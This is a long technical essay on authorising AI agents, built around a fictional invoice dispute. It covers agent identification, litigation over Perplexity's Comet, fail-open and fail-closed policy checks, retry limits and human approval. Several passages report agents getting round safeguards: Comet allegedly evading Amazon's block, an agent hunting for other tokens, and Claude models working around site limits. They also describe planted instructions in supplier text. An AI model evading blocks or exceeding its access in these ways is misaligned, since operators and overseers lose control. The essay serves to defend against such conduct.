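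This design protects against a planted instruction that tells Muse to reveal a password, because the model never receives one. It does not resolve Amazon's objection to storing credentials, since Meta confirms that the machine stores them. Muse could still misuse an account without knowing the password, because a shop treats whoever controls a signed-in session as the customer. Sentinel might prevent that, but Amazon cannot check Sentinel's decisions. Meta announced a later version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot read it. This implies that the launch version lacked that protection.

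### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The leading US precedent on user permission is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a rival social media service and accessed Facebook through users' accounts with their permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and tried to block its access, but Power continued. Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

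The court ruled for Facebook. According to Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, it held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored it on its servers. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown that person out, the friend's permission is not enough to let them back in.

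Under this rule either party can end the access. If Birch wrote to Alder and withdrew its permission, Maya's consent could not restore it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own computer sends the requests to Amazon.

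In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) alleges that Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba also alleges that when Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, Perplexity within 24 hours released a version that evaded the block. Amazon sued that November under the CFAA and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. The judge relied on *Power Ventures* in reasoning that users' consent was no longer enough once Amazon had withdrawn its own. The judge refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's possible losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges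 Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia carried a report of the exchange. The court's ruling of 4 August 2026 rejected that picture. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the reasoning at length:

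1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The assistant is a tool and not a person, however advanced it is.
3. The user's browser contacts Amazon, and Perplexity's servers do not.
4. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The court lifted the injunction without deciding whether Perplexity had authorisation. It did not overrule *Power Ventures*, explaining that the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that Power itself accessed Facebook. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could turn people who used an AI browser into criminals.

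The ruling is narrow. The judges left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service and did not decide whether a company's control over an agent could count as access in a case with different facts. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent that contacts a site without going through the user's device might fare worse. Muse contacts sites from a machine in the cloud, so Meta cannot count on the same result. Maya's agent runs on Alder's servers, but Alder is Birch's customer and arguably a user running its own tool. If Alder rented the agent from a supplier that ran it in its own cloud, the supplier would be in much the same position as Meta.

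Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on 18 August, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. On 1 December, a district judge cut parts of the complaint but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

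No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Perplexity's assistant may use Amazon. The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later.

### The agent as the user's instrument

Wu makes the fullest case for users, arguing that if Maya may read an invoice, her choice of software does not change that. Wu borrows the principle from agency law that someone sent on an errand has the sender's authority for that errand only. Wu argues that courts should presume an agent carries its user's authorisation, and drop the presumption if the provider uses the session for its own projects. Courts would treat Muse and Comet the same, because where the software runs would not matter.

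A service with the right to refuse any agent can use that right to block a competitor's agent. Amazon has its own shopping agents, and it earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity argues that Amazon objects to Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as reported in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, is also concerned about smaller developers. Its lawyers often have to discuss the risk of a CFAA claim with people who merely build new ways to use a website.

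Wu also finds Amazon inconsistent, because its Buy for Me feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites. Amazon replies that Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Since Amazon asked Meta for an opt-out too, the charge of inconsistency is fairly weak, though the commercial motive is harder to dismiss.

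### What the service has to answer for

Suppose someone signs in to Birch's portal as Maya from an unfamiliar machine and opens 40 invoices in a minute. This could be her agent or a thief with her password. If Birch cannot tell which, it has to choose between risking locking out a customer and risking exposing Alder's records. When an agent impersonates its user, Birch also can't apply separate rules to the agent or warn its developer about a fault.

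Kaba argues along these lines that Amazon must be able to monitor agents and restrict those that endanger customers' data. The letter cites published reports that attackers could use Comet's assistant to steal data. It also describes the cost of tracing disguised traffic, which Amazon had to trace again after Perplexity changed the software. Some of its other complaints are less persuasive because they concern drawbacks that customers can decide whether to accept. For example, Comet might not choose the best price or add an item to an existing delivery.

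Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments alongside McCarthy's article that operators need the power to block hostile traffic but will claim more power than they should.

The security argument is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but a weaker reason to refuse an agent that has done so, unless something is wrong with that agent or with what it is trying to do. The users' argument supports admitting agents but does little to justify disguising them. Wu defends Comet's disguise because Amazon's block was aimed at the software and left the users' credentials valid. Yet Wu's own exception requires the platform to show that a provider used a session for itself, and Wu expects the platform to find the evidence in the requests that reach its servers. Amazon can hardly do that if the agent's requests look like the customer's.

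Maya also has a practical reason not to disguise the agent. Wu points out that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use agents against its rules, though the court record doesn't show that it has closed any over Comet. If Birch had similar terms, disguising the agent would save Maya a few minutes' work but could lose Alder its account with a supplier.

### Ways for an agent to identify itself

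A *text label* such as Amazon's is easy to add and just as easy to fake. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares it to giving a name at an unmonitored door. A program that copies data in bulk could use the name of a respected agent.

A service can compare the label with the network address the request came from. Amazon, for example, publishes the addresses of Amzn-User, which fetches web pages to answer customers' questions. This check works for an operator with its own fixed servers, but not for an agent running on Maya's laptop or in a cloud where many companies share addresses.

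*Web Bot Auth*, a scheme from an IETF working group, replaces the address check with a signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address under its own domain.
2. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key, including the name of the site it is calling and an expiry time. It also states where to find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, verifies the signature and decides whether to admit that operator's agents.

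A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key recently signed a request to this site, but it contains nothing about Maya. An attacker who copies the signature may be able to reuse it at the same site until it expires, unless the site also requires a number that works only once. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so Birch still needs its own list of accepted operators.

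A *delegated token*, such as one that names both Maya and her agent, supplies that missing fact only if Birch trusts the service that issued the token.

| Method | What Birch can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | What the caller calls itself | Whether the name is true |
| Label and known network address | The request came from a machine the operator lists | Which user the agent serves, and which of several programs on that machine sent the request |
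| Signed request (Web Bot Auth) | Someone with the operator's key signed it for this site | Which user the agent serves, and whether the operator deserves trust |
| Delegated token | A trusted issuer allowed this agent to act for Maya within a stated scope | Whether Maya wanted this request, and whether a thief has copied the token |

All these methods depend on agents identifying themselves. A caller that sends no identification may be a person or an agent posing as one, so Birch will still have to look for unusual traffic whichever method it adopts.

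A service can give agents a reason to identify themselves honestly. Birch could let any agent with a valid signature read its public catalogue, and require both a signature and a delegated token for invoices. Some companies that supply retailers are already building official access for agents. Wu cites Shopify, whose Agentic Storefronts let agents find products and pay through Shopify's own systems, and a shared standard from OpenAI and Stripe for selling through agents. Infosecurity Magazine argues that common standards would cut costs, because without them each developer has to build a separate arrangement for every site.

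If Birch still wants only people in its portal, it should say in its error message that it is refusing agents, not Maya's account. Her agent can then ask her to look up the invoice herself. Alder should keep her portal password out of the sandbox so the agent cannot sign in as Maya after Birch refuses it.

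## When the check cannot be completed

When Birch blocks Maya's agent, the agent at least gets a decision, but sometimes a check ends without one. Suppose the agent is ready to ask Birch about the missing bearings. Alder's gateway passes the facts of the call to its policy engine, but the engine does not reply. The gateway must either send the call unchecked or refuse it.

A system *fails closed* if it refuses a call when it cannot complete the check, and *fails open* if it allows the call. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third state, *unevaluated*, for an action on which the check reached no verdict. This state matters more for the log than for the call. If the gateway refuses the query because the engine returned no verdict, the log should show a refusal without a verdict, since nobody has found anything wrong with the query. Counting such calls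 as violations would make Alder's agents look worse than they are, and counting them as compliant would make them look better. The paper leaves them out of the calculation. Alder should still report how many there were, or a week in which the engine was down half the time could look like a good one.

Ash, a framework for building applications, has a similar result called "unknown". According to its documentation, programmers should treat "unknown" as forbidden wherever they need a yes or a no.

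Failing closed protects Alder only if the check runs before the action. A check that runs afterwards can withhold the result, which might keep bank details away from the model, but it cannot reverse a payment.

### How a check can break

| Trigger | Example at Alder | How careless code turns it into permission |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The policy engine takes too long to reply | The gateway treats silence as no objection |
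| Crash | The program that checks calls stops running | The agent's software sends calls straight to the tool |
| Malformed policy | A new rule contains a typing mistake | The engine drops that rule and applies the others |
| Unreachable identity provider | The ledger cannot fetch the keys it needs to verify a token | The ledger accepts the token unverified |
| Unreadable answer | A classifier replies "probably fine" instead of "allow" or "block" | The code searches for the word "block" and does not find it |

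In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for refusing access when a check cannot be completed. Under their principle of *fail-safe defaults*, a system denies access by default and lists the conditions for granting it. If a mistake makes the system refuse a legitimate user, the user complains and somebody fixes it. If a system instead allows access by default and lists exclusions, a mistake lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

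The argument is weaker for agents, because an agent may look for another way to get access instead of reporting the failure. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent that hit an authentication error searched for other tokens. Alder therefore has to report failed checks to a person.

### An error is not a "no"

A policy engine that is running normally can still fail to evaluate a rule. Suppose Alder writes these two rules in Cedar, the policy language that AWS's gateway uses. The first stands in for all of Alder's ordinary permits.

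```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.label == "supplier prices" };
```

If a call arrives without a `label` field, the engine cannot evaluate the second rule, the forbid. An engine that treats this error as "false" skips the forbid, so the permit allows the call and the prices go to Birch.

Cedar is designed to skip a rule when evaluating it causes an error. Its documentation calls this "skip on error", and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes it in the same terms. Skipping is the only error-handling mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0. One of Cedar's tests combines a rule that permits everything with a forbid rule that reads a missing field, and the expected decision is "Allow".

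Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any policy produces an error. They rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies might start denying everything if the 101st contained a mistake. Cedar returns any errors along with its decision, so an application can override that decision. The cloud computing blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an "Allow" that comes with errors.

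The designers' worry is reasonable, but the 101st policy could be the one that protects Alder's prices. Their example is also extreme, because only a faulty policy with an unrestricted scope could stop every call. Cedar first checks whether a policy's scope covers the principal, action and resource in the request, and this check cannot produce an error. So even if errors led to refusal, a faulty policy about queries to Birch would not affect calls to the ledger.

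An organisation that runs Cedar itself has a narrower remedy: it can limit refusals to calls where one of the policies that failed is a forbid. A skipped permit cannot add access, so it is not a reason to stop the call.

Sankar and colleagues made the opposite choice in LeanGuard, which admits a call only if every relevant rule evaluates without error. They wanted to keep a "not" or an "or" in a rule from turning missing evidence into permission. LeanGuard attaches rules to particular tools, so a broken rule about credit notes need not stop the agent from reading an invoice.

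| Rule that produces an error | Cedar | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The only permit for the call | Refuse | Refuse |
| One permit, while another holds | Allow | Refuse |
| A forbid, while a permit holds | Allow | Refuse |

Cerbos, another policy engine, has added an option between these designs. Since version 0.55.0, it has had a strict mode that refuses a request when a rule's conditions produce an error. Without strict mode, the engine silently skips such errors.

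An administrator can also write rules that are less likely to fail. This version of Alder's forbid refuses a call with no label:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { context has label && context.label == "public" };
```

When the label is missing, the test before `&&` is false and Cedar does not evaluate the rest, so the exception does not apply and the forbid policy still applies. As One Cloud Please points out, Cedar reports an error in an expression only if it evaluates that expression, so a mistake after the `&&` may go unnoticed until a labelled call arrives.

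Some mistakes produce no error. If a forbid policy misspells a user type as `Uzer`, no request ever matches it, and Cedar warns that the policy has no effect. Overriding decisions that come with errors would not catch this mistake, but Cedar's validator would, because it compares each policy with a *schema*, a description of the types and fields that requests may contain. According to Cedar's security guide, a policy that passes validation cannot cause errors as long as the requests and data also follow the schema.

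A fail-closed setting on the gateway does not help with any of this, because the gateway has received a valid "Allow" response. An attacker may also be able to cause the error. If the model fills in the label, the attacker could plant an instruction in Birch's invoice to leave the field out.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related fault in their own software. One part stored facts as nested records and another stored them as a flat list of names. A rule about personal data worked during enforcement but silently evaluated to false when the software measured compliance, so one contract produced two different compliance rates.

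### What systems do by default

Kubernetes can send each proposed change to an outside program, called an *admission webhook*, for approval. If the webhook does not respond, Kubernetes refuses the change under the setting `Fail` and accepts it under `Ignore`. By default, Kubernetes now waits ten seconds and then applies `Fail`, although an early version of the feature defaulted to `Ignore`.

Envoy, a program that passes traffic between services, can check requests with an outside authorisation service. If that service fails, Envoy refuses the request unless an administrator has turned on `failure_mode_allow`. With that setting on, Envoy can add a header to each request it lets through because of a failure. The receiving service can then treat the request as unchecked and, for instance, answer reads but refuse changes. The sample configuration in Govcraft's *Middleware & Auth*, a guide for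 developers of web services, also refuses requests when the check fails, by setting `fail_open` to false.

Claude Code normally denies an action if the classifier in its auto mode gives no verdict. The causes Anthropic lists include rate limits, overloaded servers, timeouts, lost connections and unreadable responses. If a separate safety filter rejects the classifier's request, Claude Code tells the agent that the denial does not mean the action was judged unsafe. Before version 2.1.225, it sent the same message as for a genuine block, which could have misled the agent about the action.

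As an exception, if a conversation has grown too long for the classifier and a person is present, Claude Code may ask them to decide. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

Some of the denials are hard to find afterwards. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code leaves an action out of its "Recently denied" list if the filter rejected the classifier's request or the response was unreadable. The list therefore contains only real verdicts, but an administrator who relies on it will miss these failures.

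Two research designs also refuse an action when the check cannot be completed. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that denies or defers an agent's action if any part of the authorisation process fails. The checkpoint did so in all 200 trials of timeouts and its emergency off switch. The trials, run on a single workstation, confirm that the software follows its rule, but they do not measure how much useful work the rule would stop.

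Park, Kim and Shim (2026) apply the same rule in *PolicyGuard* to the text that programmers send to coding agents, which may contain passwords or confidential data. PolicyGuard blocks the text if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an unrecognised answer. The reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

In PolicyGuard's main test, 93 of the classifier's 927 answers were not in the required format, and the software used a fallback method to extract decisions from them. If it had strictly applied its own rule of blocking prompts when the answer is unreadable, it would have blocked a tenth of all the prompts, whether or not they contained anything sensitive.

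### The case for failing open

When a check that fails closed is down, it blocks actions even if the service it protects is working. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired sign-in token made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed checking until the software renewed the token. Claude Code now renews the token and retries the request once.

Failing closed can also block repair of the check itself. Kubernetes' documentation warns that a webhook running inside the system it guards may have to approve its own restart. If the webhook is down and its failure policy is `Fail`, it cannot restart until an administrator changes the configuration.

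Outages affect agents more than they affect people making single requests, because one task can involve dozens of calls. Suppose a task has 40 calls, each call needs three checks, and each check is available 99.9% of the time:

```
checks per task           = 40 × 3     = 120
chance that all succeed   = 0.999^120  ≈ 88.7%
chance of an outage       = 1 − 0.887  ≈ 11.3%
```

About one task in nine would meet an outage. The result depends heavily on how reliable each check is:

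| Availability of each check | One check per call | Three checks per call |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 3.9% | 11% |
| 99.99% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

These figures assume that every check fails independently, which might be true of isolated timeouts. Real outages often last minutes or hours. If each of the three services had all its downtime in one long stretch, only about 0.3% of short tasks would encounter an outage, but those tasks would lose every call. For most companies, the true share is probably between 0.3% and 11%.

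A backup checker is an obvious remedy, but assuming that the two checkers fail independently can understate the risk of losing both. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down only one millionth of the time. But a fault in Alder's sign-in service stops both checkers at once if they both need it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a similar effect in wrong answers. They gave 6,000 tasks to two copies of one language model, with the second continuing the first's work. The copies failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If the failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Some of this overlap may have come from the first copy's mistakes reaching the second, although the effect also appeared when the copies worked separately. The overlap shrank but did not disappear when the second agent used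 a model from another company. If Alder wants a second classifier as a backup, it should choose a different model on a different host, and it still should not multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

Whether to accept the lost work depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a call is harmful, *L* the loss from allowing a harmful call, and *C* the cost of blocking a good one:

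```
expected cost of allowing  = p × L
expected cost of refusing  = (1 − p) × C

refuse when  p > C / (C + L)
```

With C = $5 and L = $50,000, the threshold is 5/50,005, or about 1 in 10,000. The threshold varies greatly between calls, as these invented figures for Alder show:

| Call | C | L | Refuse if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice B-2087 | $5 | $100 | 4.8% |
| Send a query to Birch | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
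| Stop a payment that Maya has reported as fraudulent | $20,000 | $500 | 97.6% |

A single setting for the whole gateway would therefore be wrong for at least one of these calls. Waiting for the check before stopping a fraudulent payment does more harm than stopping a payment by mistake, so the gateway should normally let the call to stop it go through.

### When an attacker can cause the outage

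This calculation must use the chance of harm *given that the check has failed*. An average over all calls will be too low if attackers can make the check fail. They might flood the policy engine with requests, get the agent to omit a field that a rule needs, or prolong a conversation until it no longer fits into a classifier's request.

Suppose 1 call in 100,000 is harmful, and the check fails for 1 in 1,000 harmless calls. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a call is harmful once the check has failed:

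```
P(harmful | check failed) = h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × q)

h = share of calls that are harmful           = 0.00001
q = chance the check fails on a harmless call = 0.001
a = chance the check fails on a harmful call
```

| How often the check fails on a harmful call (a) | Chance that an unchecked call is harmful | Best choice at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, by accident only | 1 in 100,000 | Allow |
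| 10%, because the attacker sometimes causes a failure | About 1 in 1,000 | Refuse |
| 100%, because the attacker always causes a failure | About 1 in 100 | Refuse |

Every row has the same number of harmful calls. If an attacker can always disable the check, an unchecked call is a thousand times more likely to be harmful. Attackers might also make more attempts once they learned that the gateway fails open.

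If the check fails closed, someone who floods the policy engine can still stop Alder's work but can't use the outage to get the prices. At $5 each, 10,000 blocked calls cost as much as one $50,000 leak. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) treats false warnings that keep a robot stopped as an attack in their own right. The system it describes checks robots' actions against a mission that an operator has signed, but its security proofs do not cover denial of service against the gate itself. Alder would need a separate defence against flooding, such as a limit on how many checks each agent may request per minute.

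### Between open and closed

Alder can treat calls differently during an outage. The simplest compromise is to reuse recent decisions. Govcraft's guide describes a cache that keeps each decision for five minutes by default and clears it when the policy reloads. A cached decision applies only if the principal, action, resource and context all match. That may cover a repeated ledger lookup, but not a query that Maya's agent has just written for Birch. The cache can also return an "allow" after Maya has lost the permission, so Alder should not extend the five minutes because of an outage. Otherwise an attacker whose permission has been withdrawn could keep using it by keeping the policy engine down.

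AuthGuard-R's design reduces this risk by caching less. The gate can verify a mission's signature once and cache the result, but it still checks the time limit, the robot's state and the scope before every action. The gate must also record which missions are finished. If it recovers from a crash using an older copy of its records, a completed mission can become valid again, so Chepuri and Srivastava call for storage or counters that cannot be rolled back undetected.

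Another option is to *allow reads only*. Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks while the classifier is unavailable. This prevents most direct damage, but a read can still put confidential data into the agent's context, and that data may then reach a hosted model or a later message. Fetching a web page can also leak data in the URL. During an outage, Alder could let the agent read the records it needs for its current task but block every request that leaves the company.

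Changes can *wait in a queue*, much as Faramesh defers actions it cannot authorise. When the policy engine recovers, it must check each queued call against the current records, because Birch may have changed the credit while the call waited. The gateway must also tell the agent that the change has not happened yet, or the agent may tell Maya that the dispute is settled. Queues do not work for urgent actions, such as stopping the fraudulent payment.

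For that, Alder needs an *emergency override* that lets a named employee allow a specific call without a verdict. The override should expire quickly and leave a record that the call was not evaluated. It also has to work without the component that failed. For example, an administrator who must sign in through Alder's identity provider can't use the override when the identity provider is down. The agent should never be able to invoke the override, because an attacker could plant a message claiming there is an emergency.

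Robots need to be able to take some actions without waiting for approval. AuthGuard-R normally refuses an action if its checker fails, but Chepuri and Srivastava propose authorising a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy lists these actions and sets narrow conditions for using each one. If the checker crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the language model's instructions directly.

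A policy's conditions matter as much as its list of allowed actions. In an early test, the policy lacked the requirement that a robot's battery be low before it could return to base, so the gate accepted an unjustified return. It rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition. The battery reading has to come from a trusted sensor, because the attacks Chepuri and Srivastava tested include false emergencies meant to make a robot stop or go back.

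Alder's equivalent would be a short list of actions that cannot send data outside the company or change its accounts. Its choices for Maya's task could look like this:

| Call | If the gateway gets no decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query the ledger | Use a decision less than five minutes old, or pass the call on if the ledger can still complete its own check | A second check remains, unless both depend on the service that failed |
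| Send a query to Birch | Refuse | The gateway is the last check that Alder controls |
| Accept a credit note | Hold the call, then check it again against current records | A delay costs little, and a wrong settlement may be hard to reverse |
| Pause the task and notify Maya | Allow under a fixed rule stored on the agent's own machine | The rule needs no outside service, and the message stays inside Alder |

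## After the decision: retries, human approval and withdrawn permission

When Alder's gateway refuses a call, Maya's agent still has a task to finish, so it will probably keep trying. Its next step depends partly on the refusal message. Suppose the agent tries to accept Birch's credit note before Maya has confirmed it. If the message is only "denied", the agent may send the same call again. The agent can ask Maya to confirm the credit note if the message lists her confirmation as a requirement.

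### What to tell a refused agent

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of such explanations in simulated customer service tasks, using their rule-based checker, LeanGuard. In one set of runs, an agent whose call was refused learned only that the call had not run. In the other set, it also received the rules the call had broken and a hint in plain English, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

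| Result for five models, 1,390 runs each way | Bare denial | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed after meeting the missing requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The rise in completed actions is unlikely to be due to chance, but even with feedback the agents recovered fewer than one in ten refused actions. Some of the others could not be recovered because they had no permitted version. Feedback also raised task success for four of the five models. The largest model did worse with feedback, though mostly on tasks where the agent with feedback had never received a denial.

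A detailed reason for a denial can reveal too much to another organisation, just as it can when an account match fails. LeanGuard's record of a denial can include the evidence behind it, which at Birch might come from another customer's account. Disclosing a precise limit is also risky, because if Birch's message says that credit for more than ten bearings needs approval, an agent following a planted instruction could request credit for ten bearings five times.

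Within Alder, the gateway can usually give the agent the failed rule. Birch should send an outside agent only what it needs to choose its next step:

```json
{
  "decision": "refused",
  "code": "confirmation_required",
  "next_step": "Ask the account holder to confirm in the portal",
  "reference": "R-70418"
}
```

The reference number lets Birch's staff find the full reason in their log if Alder complains. Birch should send the same reply for an invoice that does not exist as for one that belongs to somebody else.

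Maya's agent should also treat Birch's reply as outside text, because it could contain an instruction to attach Alder's full order list and try again.

### Repairs that a computer can prove

A checker can also look for a permitted version of the refused call. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. If the agent proposes to spend another 70, the checker can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. LeanGuard's search tries a fixed list of edits that should preserve the user's intent, and returns an edited call only with a proof that the policy allows it.

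The researchers replayed 1,613 denials from the customer service tests. A value in the call's arguments caused 252 of them, and an edit might fix these. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252 (35%), typically in two milliseconds. Most of the repairs sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

The search ran after the tests had finished, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent made the repaired call on its own later in the task. Sixteen of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66. The repairs therefore seem useful, although an agent that finds the fix may also be handling the rest of its task better.

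The proof shows only that the checker's suggested call complies with the policy, so Maya still has to decide whether she wants it. If her agent tries to accept credit for 60 bearings and the checker suggests 50, she has to confirm the new number. Birch should be wary of sending these suggestions to other companies, because each one is the nearest permitted call and so reveals the limit.

### Limits on retries

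When Claude Code's auto mode denies a tool call, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. That instruction may not be enough to prevent workarounds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's models taking unintended actions on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of those actions involved working around a restriction instead of stopping.

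According to Anthropic, auto mode counts denials and, after three in a row or 20 in total, stops the agent and prompts the user to decide what to do. If no user is available, it ends the process. Below those limits, a mistaken denial usually leads to only one retry.

The classifier's error rates help to judge these limits. At its false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes only harmless calls would expect 20 denials after about 5,000 calls. One that reaches 20 much sooner probably has a faulty configuration or keeps attempting something it should not. At its 17% miss rate for overeager actions, three attempts would give such an action a good chance of getting through if each verdict were independent:

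```
chance that at least one of 3 attempts passes = 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%
```

The true figure is probably lower for near-identical attempts, because the classifier is likely to classify them the same way. It could be closer to 43% for an agent that changes its approach each time. For its most serious prohibitions, such as sending out competitors' prices, Alder should stop the agent at the first denial. It should also count denials across the whole task, or an agent could get a new allowance of denials by starting a helper.

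### When nobody knows whether the call worked

A timeout needs different treatment from a denial because the action may already have happened. Suppose Maya has confirmed the credit note and her agent sends the acceptance to Birch, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the agent sends it again, Birch might credit Alder twice.

Ordinary software handles this by giving an operation one number and reusing it for every attempt, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan after a timeout. Maya's agent might request two credits of 25 bearings, each with a new number, and Birch could not tell that they replace the first request.

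Alder's gateway can prevent this by setting a limit for the whole task, here 50 bearings on invoice B-2087. It reserves the full amount before it sends the first acceptance, which leaves nothing for a second. The gateway has to check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents could each reserve the same 50 bearings. The gateway should release the reservation only when Birch confirms that the first attempt failed. LeanGuard likewise keeps a reservation while the outcome is unknown.

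### When to ask a person

Asking Maya before every call would be safe only if she read every request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not show that the users were careless. But a person who almost always approves has little reason to keep reading closely, a problem called *approval fatigue*. The paid testers in Anthropic's August test approved most of the plainly dangerous commands.

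Zhou and Zhang would save questions for two situations: the agent needs more authority than it has, or an ambiguity affects whether an action is authorised. Before it asks for more authority, the agent should look for another way to do the job:

```
find a plan π that is good enough for the task, with A(π) ⊆ G
```

A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs, and G is the set the agent already has. Suppose Maya's agent plans to send Birch the whole order record. That plan needs permission to disclose the record, but the task doesn't, because the agent can send just the quantity received. Asking Maya to approve this plan would wrongly suggest that she had to choose between disclosing the record and leaving the invoice unresolved.

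The timing of a question matters too. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, so that the agent can learn what it needs before it asks for anything more. At the start of the job, Maya could only have answered a vague question about resolving discrepancies. Once the agent has read the ledger and heard from Birch, she can answer a precise one:

```
Accept Birch's credit note for 50 bearings?

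Invoice:       B-2087
Effect:        Final settlement. Alder gives up its claim to the 50.
Sent to Birch: Invoice number and your acceptance
Alternative:   Wait while Birch traces the second shipment
Valid:         Once, until 15:10
```

The gateway should build this approval request from the call itself, not from the agent's description, because a planted instruction could make the agent describe a final settlement as a routine query. Alder should not ask Maya to overrule a failed signature check, because she has no way to judge it.

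### Why an approval should cover one action

If Maya's approval covered Birch's credit notes in general, her agent could use it to accept a much worse offer next month. People and models both tend to interpret approvals too broadly. Anthropic found that, in the cases auto mode's classifier missed, the classifier sometimes treated approval of a similar earlier action as consent to a new one. An exact approval needs no interpretation, because the gateway only has to compare the proposed call with the one Maya saw.

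The approval should expire because the facts may change. If the missing bearings arrive tomorrow, Alder will no longer need the credit. The approval should work only once, so that neither a retry nor an attacker can repeat the settlement. Sankar and colleagues count a single-use operation as used when LeanGuard sends the call. If LeanGuard waited for the result, the agent could use the same approval again in the meantime. Maya can also withdraw an approval that the agent hasn't used.

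Exact approvals lead to more approval requests, which tire the people answering them. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request. For example, a single approval from Maya could cover any number of questions to Birch about invoice B-2087 until the end of the day, as long as they concerned only the quantities ordered and received. Accepting a credit note would still need its own approval.

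An exact approval is no use if the system records the wrong answer. In the customer service tests, a model simulated the trusted confirmation screen, and an audit found that it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. To avoid this error, Alder should record Maya's own click.

### When permission ends during a job

Suppose Maya moves to another department while her agent is working, and Alder withdraws her access to the ledger. Blocking new sign-ins does not stop everything she started. Zhou and Zhang observe that what a withdrawal can prevent depends on how far each operation has progressed:

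| State of the work | What withdrawing permission does | What Alder still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A call is waiting in a queue | Nothing, if the queue relies on the earlier decision | Check permission again when the call leaves the queue |
| A sub-agent is still running | Prevents it from getting new tokens | Tell it to stop, and reject the tokens it holds |
| Birch has received a request but has not replied | Prevents a retry | Ask Birch to cancel the request or report its outcome |
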